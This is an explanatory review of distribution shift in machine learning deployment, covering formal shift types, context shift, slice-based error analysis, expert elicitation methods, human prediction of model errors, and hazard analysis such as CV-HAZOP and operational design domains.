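# Identifying the dimensions of distribution shift that affect machine learning performance in deployment

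## What a dimension of distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers use to train and test a machine learning model (the source data) and the data that the model receives in use (the deployment data). For example, a high test score on photographs from sunny afternoons in one city is a poor guide to how often a pedestrian detector will fail in cars that drive through another city at night.

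A dimension of distribution shift is a condition that people can describe in words and that can vary between the source data and deployment. Examples include lighting, the hospital a patient goes to, and the language of a message. Most deployments differ from the source data on many dimensions at once, but only some of these differences reduce accuracy. The standard statistical vocabulary for shift describes how the data distribution changes, but it is much less useful for finding out what changed in the world.

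### The formal types of shift

Write x for an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and y for its label, the answer that the model should give. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. With 1 for the source data and 2 for the deployment data, a distribution shift is any case in which

P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y).

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), having found at least six names for the same idea in the literature. They recommended "dataset shift", a name taken from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. "Distribution shift" has since become a common name for the same thing.

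The joint distribution factors in two ways, where the bar means "given":

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

An X shift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(x) with P(y|x) unchanged. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the example of a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk associated with any particular set of habits. Storkey argues that a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly would need no correction, since its predictions would be as good for each set of habits after the ban as before. Real models only approximate P(y|x), so a shift in P(x) can make them less accurate. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can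 be reasonably accurate overall but badly wrong in the region where the deployment data lie.

A label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) with P(x|y) unchanged. Illness is the usual example, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain infection have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the infection, about 7% of patients with a fever have it. If an outbreak raises the share of infected patients to 10%, about 47% of patients with a fever have it, even though the infection causes fever as often as before. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* makes the same point about pandemics, that the probability of disease given the symptoms can rise while P(x|y) stays fixed.

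Some papers misprint the definition of prior probability shift. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) lists it as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged, when the unchanged term should be P(x|y). The error apparently comes from Groh's source, Moreno-Torres and colleagues, whose numbered definition holds P(x|y) fixed but whose closing summary has P(y|x) in its place. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over all inputs, so if P(y) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, P(x) must have changed too, and the supposed label shift is actually an X shift. The wrong formula also obscures the remedy for a known label shift, which is to put the new P(y) into Bayes' rule and recompute P(y|x). The error still appears in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), although recent surveys such as *Reliable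 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) have the standard version.

A Y|X shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now has a different label, or has the same labels in different proportions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose clinical definition changed from Sepsis-2, which relied on inflammatory markers, to Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction. The same patient chart could be labeled differently under the two definitions.

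Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserved the term concept shift for cases in which only one factor changes. They thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer, and considered them impossible to solve. Later writers disagree that these changes are rarer. Groh holds that most real shifts alter the inputs, the labels and the relation between them, and Butler and colleagues think the same of shifts in health care.

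The arrival of COVID-19 shows how much a single event can change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from a sepsis warning system in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some had a new disease that routines designed for bacterial sepsis might not suit. These figures show that the model's inputs changed. What an alert meant plausibly changed too, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

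### Types and causes

None of these types specifies a cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that works well at the hospital where it was developed but badly at a second one. Investigators notice that the distribution of inputs differs, which looks like an X shift, so they try the standard correction of giving more weight to source patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps. Someone then discovers that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the right correction was to calibrate the measurements.

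A Y|X shift is just as ambiguous. P(y|x) may change because the disease or its treatment has changed, because the records now cover a different selection of patients, or because some unrecorded influence on both input and label has become more common. These causes can produce the same statistical pattern but require different repairs. Sometimes an administrative rule causes the shift. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that learns to associate a doctor's order for a lactate test with a high chance of sepsis. If the hospital adopts a policy of ordering the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis, even though the patients haven't changed.

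A single cause can also produce different types of shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues show for biased sampling. If the chance that a case enters the source data depends only on its input, the bias can produce an X shift. If the chance depends only on the label, it can produce a label shift, and if it depends on both, any of the types may follow. They stress that biased sampling and changing environments can cause a shift but are not types of shift.

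Some researchers have renamed the types of shift to include their causes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates population shift, where the patients differ in age, diet or genetics, from acquisition shift, where the scanner or the imaging protocol differs. Both can change P(x), and the classical vocabulary uses one term for both. Comparing the images alone may not show which shift has happened, so someone also needs to know about the hospitals.

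### Context shift

Groh argues that a distribution shift is "merely a symptom" of changes in how people create, collect and curate data, and that making a model more reliable requires dealing with those changes directly. Groh calls them context shifts, which are changes in the process behind the data that a person would recognise as meaningful. A simple case is the difference between a photograph collection from before 2010 that contains only flip phones and one from after 2018 that contains smartphones.

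Deepfake detection is a less obvious example. The largest benchmark at the time held 128,154 videos based on performances by 960 actors, in ten-second clips of unknown people making uncontroversial statements in nondescript places. Groh and colleagues gave the leading detector on that benchmark two deepfakes of political leaders, Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, and it put the probability that they were fakes at 2% and 8%. Groh concedes that two videos are only an anecdote, but the example shows why identifying dimensions of shift is useful. A developer who knows that the benchmark has no politicians, news conferences or crowds can work out roughly what videos to add, which is not possible from knowing only that the joint distribution has changed.

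A drawback of this view is that context shift can't be measured the way distribution shift can. A statistician can test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) did this with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, by reducing the records to a model's outputs and comparing the outputs for source and deployment patients. No such test exists for context. Groh writes that dealing with it completely would require learning the distribution of the entire population and how it changes over time and space, which is rarely known outside synthetic datasets and games. Storkey had already remarked that the potential reasons for a shift are no doubt infinite. Groh therefore advises developers, data engineers and subject experts to draw up a first-order, non-exhaustive list of the dimensions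 on which context is likely to change, though no calculation can confirm that the list is long enough.

The most meaningful changes are also not always the ones that produce measurable shifts. Two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a high-sensitivity version in February 2015, and Subasri and colleagues detected no data shift from the change. At another hospital, changes in the number of times two other laboratory tests were performed did produce shifts, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients. An expert making a list in advance could easily have ranked the new troponin test above the changes in the other two.

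Performance can also fall without any obvious change in meaningful features, which is a bigger problem for Groh's position. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, and followed the original procedures closely. Models still lost between 3% and 15% in performance. Groh reports the result and accepts that no such change explains it. Some harmful shifts may have no name that a person would think of, and a search for dimensions would miss them.

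### How a dimension changes performance

A dimension affects a model's total error in two ways: its values become more or less common, or the error rate within a value changes. The total is a weighted average,

total error = sum over values of (share of the data with that value × error rate for that value),

and either number in each product can move. Suppose that the pedestrian detector makes errors on 5% of daytime images and 25% of night-time images.

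| Situation | Share of night images | Error by day | Error by night | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 10% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| More night driving | 40% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| More night driving, and harder nights | 40% | 5% | 35% | 17% |

In the source data, the total error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the share of night images rises to 40% and the error rates by day and by night stay the same, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%. An engineer who retested the detector separately on fresh daytime and night-time images would not detect this 6-point rise, because it comes entirely from the change in mix. The remaining 4 points come from the higher error rate at night.

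The split into 6 points and 4 points depends on the order of the steps. If the night error rises to 35% first, while only 10% of images are still from the night, the total error goes from 7% to 8%, and the change of mix then adds 9 points instead of 6. The total is 17% in either order. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) handles this problem by comparing error rates on a mix of cases that source and deployment have in common. The decomposition works for the full input x, where the two parts are the effects of X shift and Y|X shift. It also works for any other variable, including metadata that the model never receives, such as the time of day.

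When data is grouped by a single dimension, a rise in the error rate within one group often means that another dimension has shifted. Suppose the error rate at night is 20% in dry weather and 60% in rain. If the share of night images showing rain rises from one-eighth to three-eighths, the overall night error rate rises from 25% to 35%. Someone who records only day and night would see a change in the error rate, while someone who also records the weather would see a change in the mix of conditions.

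A dimension can also vary greatly without harming performance. If the detector's error were 5% both by day and by night, the share of night images could rise from 10% to 90% and the overall error would stay at 5%. Many of the shifts that statistical tests detect in practice are harmless in this way. Whether a dimension matters therefore depends on the model as much as on the conditions it is deployed in. A detector with an infrared camera might work equally well in the dark, so lighting might not matter for it, but fog or hot weather could.

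The calculation needs an error rate for every value, and the source data may not supply one. If the test set has no night images, for example, there is no error rate to multiply by 40%. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives a hospital example. We can use data from an emergency department to estimate how a model would perform if events already in the data became more or less frequent, but we can't reliably use them to estimate how it would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

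### Slices

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a value on one or more dimensions, such as night-time images, or night-time images in rain. A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one slice. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial programs that classify gender from photographs, which Groh cites, found error rates below 1% for men with light skin and as high as 35% for women with dark skin. The commonly used benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. If a slice with a 35% error rate makes up 2% of a test set, it adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate, which few developers would notice. The first stage of the statistical test in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore checks whether any subgroup has suffered an unacceptably large loss of performance, regardless of the average change.

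Developers can't inspect every slice, because even ten dimensions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few examples or none. They therefore need a way to choose which dimensions to examine. They can draw on the knowledge of people who work in the field, examine what the dataset contains and how it was created, look for what the model's errors have in common, or compare the source data with data from deployment.

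## Asking experts what will change

People often know about a change in deployment before any data can show it. A laboratory manager may know months ahead that a hospital will replace its troponin test, and a sales team knows which country its company will enter next. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such judgements. For distribution shift, it should produce a list of dimensions likely to change, and sometimes estimates of how much each will change. Groh advises aiming for a first-order, non-exhaustive list, which means starting with the conditions most likely to matter and accepting that the list will miss some.

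### Whom to ask, and what

The developers, data engineers and subject experts whom Groh would bring together know different things. Take the sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders for lactate tests. A developer knows that the order is an input, and a senior doctor knows that the hospital plans to order the test more often. Only someone who knows both facts can see that the model's predictions will get worse.

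The model's users and the people it affects are also worth asking. Nurses know which readings staff enter hours late. People who appear in the data may know where the labels are wrong. In discussing software that reads emotions from faces, Groh points out that people fake smiles to appease their managers. He adds that an outside observer may judge a face differently than a close friend or the person themselves would.

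Groh proposes a set of questions about the task. The table applies them to a hypothetical sepsis warning system.

| Question | Possible answer | Dimensions to consider |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Warn staff of sepsis before a patient deteriorates | Clinical definition of sepsis |
| For whom? | Adults on general wards | Age, type of ward |
| When and where? | Three hospitals, at all hours | Hospital, season, time of day |
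| Why? | To start treatment earlier | How quickly staff respond |
| What interventions might alter the inputs or labels? | Treatment after an alert, a new testing policy | Treatment, frequency of tests |
| How is the task measured? | By diagnosis codes entered at discharge | Coding practice |

The question about interventions is easy to overlook. If staff treat a patient because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records, even though it may have been correct.

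Groh argues that a team without clear answers doesn't know what its model should generalise to. Even clear answers don't help much unless the test data match them. If the hospitals plan to use the system for children and the test data contain none, the team has identified age as a dimension of shift but can't yet measure its effect. Groh also asks about the source data, including who appears in it, who labelled it, and which incentives shaped it. Any condition that differs between the data and the intended use is a candidate for the list.

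Groh's own list for facial expression software contains lighting, head pose, objects that cover the face, skin tone, ethnicity, age, gender and background. One neural network's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 94.8% across seven collections of faces, but according to Groh, nobody has reported how much each of these conditions contributes to this variation.

The wording of a question affects the answer, and experts are more likely to say yes to a leading question such as "Could lighting be a problem?" Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, avoided this in seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. They asked participants to walk through particular incidents, using neutral questions such as how the problem had surfaced and how the team had found its cause. The facilitators also went round the table so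 that people in every role spoke, and checked their interpretations with the participants before the session ended. The groups discussed monitoring practice, but the same approach would suit a session on dimensions of shift, because people tend to remember incidents better than abstract categories.

### Recording and combining the answers

Each entry on the list should include what will differ, why it might affect the model, who suggested it, and what data could be used to check it. "Different hospital" is too vague because it could refer to the patients, the monitoring equipment or the testing policy, and each would need a different check.

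Whoever merges the lists should combine duplicates but keep items that only one person named. A majority vote would tend to remove the new troponin test if only the laboratory manager had heard of it. The team can then rank the dimensions by how common each value will be and how often the model will be wrong on cases with that value, since these two quantities determine a dimension's effect on total error. Experts can estimate how common each value will be from their knowledge of the deployment, but it is better to measure the model's error rate on data wherever data exist.

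Several well-known biases can distort group estimates. People tend to stay close to the first number that comes up (anchoring), a senior or talkative member can sway the others (dominance), and people give ranges that are too narrow (overconfidence).

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, makes it harder for one expert to dominate by keeping the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they answer again. The first round is often an open question, so the method works well for listing possible changes.

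The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is better suited to estimating numbers, such as the share of a pedestrian detector's images that will come from night driving.

1. Each expert privately writes down the lowest plausible share, the highest plausible share and a best estimate, in that order, and then says how likely the range is to contain the true value.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses the evidence and the reasons for any differences.
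3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

Thinking about the extremes first makes it harder for experts to anchor on their own best estimate, and writing down their first answers privately stops an early speaker from anchoring the group. Experts don't need to reach a consensus, so a dominant member has less influence over the result.

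The question about confidence deals with overconfidence, at least in part. Suppose that an expert gives a range of 20% to 50% with a best estimate of 40%, and is 70% confident in the range. The facilitator can stretch it to a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/70:

lower end = 40 − (40 − 20) × 90/70 ≈ 14%

upper end = 40 + (50 − 40) × 90/70 ≈ 53%.

With the detector's earlier error rates of 5% by day and 25% by night, the total error would be 13% at the best estimate and between about 8% and 16% across the stretched range. If an error of 16% is acceptable, the team can spend its time on another dimension. The stretching is a rule of thumb, and if the expert is badly overconfident, the stretched range will still be too narrow.

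No protocol can elicit knowledge that nobody in the group has. Hazard analysts use fixed guide words, which can remind people of conditions they would otherwise forget, but some changes have no obvious name. In the ImageNet replication, for example, accuracy fell and no one could name the cause.

### The deepfake benchmark

Someone with domain knowledge can notice what is missing from the deepfake benchmark described earlier. Its clips of unknown actors test whether a detector can recognise videos altered by any of seven techniques. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, wrote that running thousands of submissions on videos participants never saw gave an "extremely accurate picture" of the state of the art. Hiding the videos stops participants from tuning their detectors to them, but it doesn't show how a detector would perform in contexts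 the benchmark lacks.

Groh compared the benchmark's task with the real one, which is to find videos that impersonate innocent people and deceive viewers. Harmful deepfakes seemed likely to show politicians and public speeches, and the benchmark had neither. This was Groh's own observation, with no expert panel described, so the case supports using domain knowledge but offers little evidence about any particular way of eliciting it.

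The leading detector's failure on two deepfakes of political leaders is only an anecdote. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the benchmark's winning detector was only 78% accurate even on a set of 54 of the benchmark's own clips, half of them fakes. A detector that missed 22% of all fakes would miss both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), and two videos of famous leaders are hardly a random sample.

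A larger test of other detectors also found poor performance on political material. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos, some real and some fake, posted between 2018 and September 2025. On the videos, the best detector from a university or government programme had an AUC of 74%, so it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the highest AUC on the videos, at 85%.

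These results don't establish that detectors fail because the media show politicians, since the political media also differed from laboratory fakes in resolution, in the tools used to make them, and in the compression that social media platforms apply to uploads. Lin and colleagues found large differences in the images' frequency spectra, which describe fine patterns in the pixels and depend little on what the picture shows. A detector could therefore fail on a compressed video of an unknown actor for the same reason it fails on one of a president. Groh did not name compression among the missing contexts. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary the person in the video while keeping the compression and the generating tool the same.

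In Groh's example from dermatology, the expected dimension matches the result more closely. Commercial face analysis programs had made more errors on dark skin, which suggested that programs for diagnosing skin disease might too. In one test set for such a program, only 2.7% of people had the second-darkest of six skin types, and only one person had the darkest. A more diverse collection of images later showed that leading models did make more errors on dark skin. But Groh gave this reasoning after the results were available, so the example is not a clean test of whether experts can predict which dimensions will matter.

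### Asking experts after deployment

Experts are also useful once a model is running, when the team can see that its data have shifted but doesn't know why. A participant in Leest and colleagues' 2025 focus groups said that it is easy to monitor whether metrics go up or down, but that "they naturally go up or down". In two of the seven sessions, teams described asking analysts or other domain experts to explain a shift, which might come from a marketing campaign or a supply problem. In five sessions, knowledge of what correct output looks like remained largely in people's heads, and one practitioner described colleagues as the team's monitoring tool.

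This arrangement is slow because every alert requires someone to find the right colleague. Automatic retraining adds another problem. One participant described a temporary event that affected the training data. The retrained model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the event ended. Someone who knew the event was temporary could have advised against retraining.

*Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting this knowledge in advance. Its example is a web shop's model that predicts which customers will leave, based on their age and recent page visits. If the shop advertises to young people, the average age of its customers changes but the relation between inputs and label does not, so this is an X shift. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and become more likely to leave than the model predicts,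 which is a Y|X shift. Both events change the inputs, so a program that monitors only the inputs can't tell the harmless event from the harmful one until the labels arrive, which may take a month or a year.

Under the proposal, engineers interview colleagues in marketing, product development, business strategy and data engineering about events that could cause a Y|X shift. They also look through the model's past for drops in performance that coincided with changes in the inputs. They then write a record for each event. An invented record for the competitor's campaign might look like this:

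| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Customer loss model, version 3 |
| Event | Competitor launches a product line for young people |
| Effect on inputs | Page visits by customers under 25 fall by 30%, with a spread of 10 points |
| Likelihood | Moderate |
| Character of the shift | Severe, sudden, lasts two months, may recur |
| Response | Use a simpler model until the campaign ends |

When the inputs shift, a program compares the recent data D with each recorded scenario M by Bayes' rule:

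P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × P(D|M).

P(M) comes from the expert's rating of how likely the event is. P(D|M) is the probability of the recent data under the scenario, averaged over the values the expert considered possible. The program also compares each scenario with a reference model built from the training data and shows the engineer how much better or worse the scenario explains the shift.

An expert's stated uncertainty has a large effect on this comparison. Suppose an expert predicts that a campaign will bring the average customer age to 18, and it turns out to be 22. If the expert used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the true value is four standard deviations away. With a standard deviation of four years, it is only one standard deviation away, and the probability density at 22 is about 450 times as high. If the average had been exactly 18, the narrower distribution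 would have had the higher density, but only by a factor of four. In the simulations by Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, the program could identify scenarios even when the experts' estimates were far off, provided the experts had said they were uncertain.

The 2024 paper tests the method only in those simulations, and none of the practitioners in the 2025 focus groups used a method of this kind in production. The method also has the main weakness of any list, which is that it may be incomplete. If nobody recorded an event, the program has no scenario for it and may attribute the shift to the recorded event that resembles it most.

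### How well people predict a model's errors

Knowing that a condition will change is different from knowing that a model will fail because of it. Groh cites initial evidence that human intuition predicts fairly accurately when models will misclassify common objects. This evidence comes from a 2020 conference abstract by Zhou, Nartker and Firestone, who later published what appears to be the full study.

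Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used ordinary photographs that consistently fool many recognition systems. A system might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. Participants with no special training accurately predicted which photographs the systems would get wrong. In later experiments, participants predicted what the wrong label would be, and could anticipate errors even when the pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream.

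This is good evidence that people can recognise a difficult picture. Elicitation is harder, because an expert has to think of the difficult condition without a picture. The photographs were also extreme cases, and in the first four experiments participants chose between two options.

The evidence is more disputed for adversarial images, which someone has created or altered to fool a model. In the first experiment of Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), 200 people chose, for each of 48 such images, between the machine's label and one taken at random from the other images. People could anticipate the machine's choices in this experiment and seven others. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and to the small number of options. Agreement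 fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for these factors. Reviewers of the reply pointed out that its reanalysis of the original data still showed people doing better than chance. People apparently have some ability to predict these errors, but how well they do depends heavily on how researchers test them.

Explanations of a model's decisions don't reliably help. In an experiment from *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people tried to identify the wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. They were right 73% of the time without an explanation and 63% with a machine-generated visual one. But *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that both examples and maps of the important parts of an image helped people catch errors.

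Folke and colleagues found in earlier work that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way they do. This assumption will often mislead them, because *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, but different mistakes from people. An expert who finds night-time images hard may overestimate how much darkness affects a detector and never consider a change in image compression that no person would notice.

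People can also be wrong about what language models can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Some of the expectations were badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model, Llama-2 70B, got the arithmetic question wrong.

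Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models. If people used a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. If they required 99% confidence, as they might when mistakes have serious consequences, GPT-4 matched worst, at 0.379, though the other models scored only slightly higher, between 0.381 and 0.392. The scores relied on a language model trained to imitate the participants' judgements, and all eight models are now old.

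The more lasting contribution of Vafa and colleagues is to show how people's beliefs can cause a distribution shift. A standard test measures a model f on a fixed distribution of questions P(x). In use, people choose the questions, partly according to what they think the model can do, so the distribution becomes h(x|f) and the accuracy is

sum over questions of h(x|f) × (1 if f answers x correctly, 0 if not).

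A more capable model can therefore be less accurate in use. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its users realise this and ask it nothing else. Its accuracy in use is 100%. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus. Its users assume it can do all three and ask equal numbers of each kind of question, so its accuracy is 67%.

None of these studies asked domain experts to list conditions in advance and then checked the list against a deployed model's errors, which would be the most direct test of this method. Most of the participants were members of the public. The results are still a reason to ask experts mainly about the deployment and to treat their opinions about the model's weaknesses as suggestions to test. Users should also be asked what they expect the model to do well, because they will probably give it those tasks even if no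 one has tested it on them.

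## Listing conditions with hazard analysis

People who list conditions from memory tend to name the ones that have caused trouble before. Safety engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to prompt people to think of others. A team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each property of each part departed from the design. The chemical company ICI developed the technique in the 1960s, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide *Effective revalidation of risk assessments delta HAZOP*.

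The team combines each property with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe in a chemical plant, "no flow" suggests a blockage, and "reverse flow" suggests liquid running backwards. The team has to consider every combination, including ones nobody would have brought up otherwise.

The same approach could work for the hypothetical sepsis warning system. "More" applied to lactate tests could mean a policy of ordering the test more often. "Late" applied to vital signs could mean that nurses enter readings hours after taking them, and "other than" applied to the troponin test could mean that a different test has replaced it.

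### How CV-HAZOP works

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They wanted a checklist for any program that extracts information from images, so they analysed a generic vision system instead of a particular product. The analysis had five steps.

1. **Model the system.** Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that causes a loss of information.
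2. **Split the model into locations.** There are seven: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. **List each location's parameters.** The medium has five, namely transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The seven locations have 52 in total.
4. **Choose the guide words.** Seven are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Zendel and colleagues added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".
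5. **Interpret each combination.** For every parameter and guide word, the experts write down what the combination could mean, what its direct consequence would be, and what hazard could follow.

The table shows three entries from the checklist, slightly simplified.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Too much light in the scene | Lit objects are overexposed |
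| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The object looks uniform | The algorithm can't reliably match points between images |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand at regular intervals | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses individual objects |

Consequences and hazards have separate columns because a consequence may be harmless. For example, a row of identical fence posts is no problem for a program that only has to recognise a fence, but a program that measures distance by matching points between two cameras may match a post in one image with the post next to it in the other.

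The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. The final list had 947 entries. In an account of the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. At least three of the 2015 paper's authors covered each location, and the contributors compared and discussed their results.

Each entry identifies a dimension and a value that might cause trouble. For example, applying "less" to the transparency of the medium gives fog. A team would still need to estimate how common fog will be in its deployment, because the list doesn't include that.

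A HAZOP can only be as complete as its model of the system. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the whole study depends on the choice of parameters, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. If nobody lists a parameter, no guide word will reveal it. For example, CV-HAZOP models the path of light through a camera, so it has no obvious place for a change in how annotators label pedestrians.

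### Do the listed hazards cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, in which an algorithm compares images from two cameras to work out how far away things are. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries were relevant, 552 did not apply, and 106 could not be checked from the existing test data. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three datasets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, had the most, with 76, or about a quarter. The two versions of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes, had 34 and 57.

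The experts outlined the areas where hazards appeared, and the team ran six algorithms on the images. Depending on the algorithm and dataset, the error rate in hazard areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. As a control, the team measured error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size. These were about the same as for the whole image, so the small size of the hazard areas alone didn't explain their higher error rates.

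The KITTI results were erratic because much of the ground truth was missing. KITTI's ground-truth distances came from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials interfere with laser scanners too. Only 37% of the pixels in hazard areas had a measured distance, compared with 46% of pixels overall. A condition that damages the ground truth as well as the model's input can therefore look less harmful than it is, or drop out of the results.

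Analysts also interpreted the generic entries differently. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) reduced about 750 candidate entries to 117 hazards, each with a specific description of what a stereo image must show. For example, "Medium, less, transparency" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. At least two people then checked each of five datasets or dataset families (Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI Training) for these hazards. They found 48. Another 50 appeared in none of the datasets, including a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen, and one camera being slightly out of focus. The other 19 were apparently disputed, too small in the image or without ground truth.

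The team then ran stereo algorithms (nine according to the abstract, although the text names eight) on the datasets. For each algorithm, they sorted the images into five levels of difficulty by the share of pixels that were badly wrong, from under 5% to at least 50%. Images with listed hazards were over-represented at the two hardest levels and under-represented at the two easiest, in every dataset and for every algorithm. The paper shows this only in bar charts, with no overall correlation, so it is hard to say how strong the relationship is.

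The way the analysts chose images probably exaggerated the hazards' effect. When several images showed the same hazard, they preferred one with no other hazard, and otherwise took the one where the hazard was strongest and covered the largest area. Milder cases may be much easier. The results are good evidence that the checklist contains conditions that matter for stereo vision. But neither study compared the checklist with a list experts wrote from memory, so the results don't show how much the guide words added.

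*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer et al., 2023) extends the earlier camera hazard analysis to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and shows that the same condition can affect the two sensors very differently. Five experts listed 136 LiDAR hazards, each linked to an existing entry for stereo cameras. The team then used automatic detectors to find driving images with camera hazards and inspected the LiDAR data from the same moments. Of 639 images flagged for particles such as fog or spray, 426 (67%) had at least some possible damage to the matching LiDAR data. For overexposure, the figure was only 228 of 2,691 (8%), mostly because the overexposed area was often bright sky, which returns no laser signal anyway.

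Laboratory tests gave similarly mixed results. The LiDAR measured straight through a glass pitcher to the wall behind it, with an average error of 1.7 metres. Shining infrared lamps on a test object had no noticeable effect, but pointing them directly at the sensor left gaps in the data. Each entry in a hazard list is therefore a hypothesis that a team still has to test on its own system.

### Operational design domains

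An operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions under which a system should work, whereas a HAZOP starts from possible failures. ODDs come from automated driving, where a company might design a car to drive itself only on motorways in good weather.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a mathematical version. Engineers describe the world with attributes A₁, …, Aₙ, such as road type, and give each attribute a set of possible values D₁, …, Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations:

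OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the part of the operational domain where every statement is true. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive itself only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. If road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, these two attributes have six combinations, and only one is in the ODD. During a journey, the car can check whether current conditions satisfy the specification, as long as it has sensors for every attribute.

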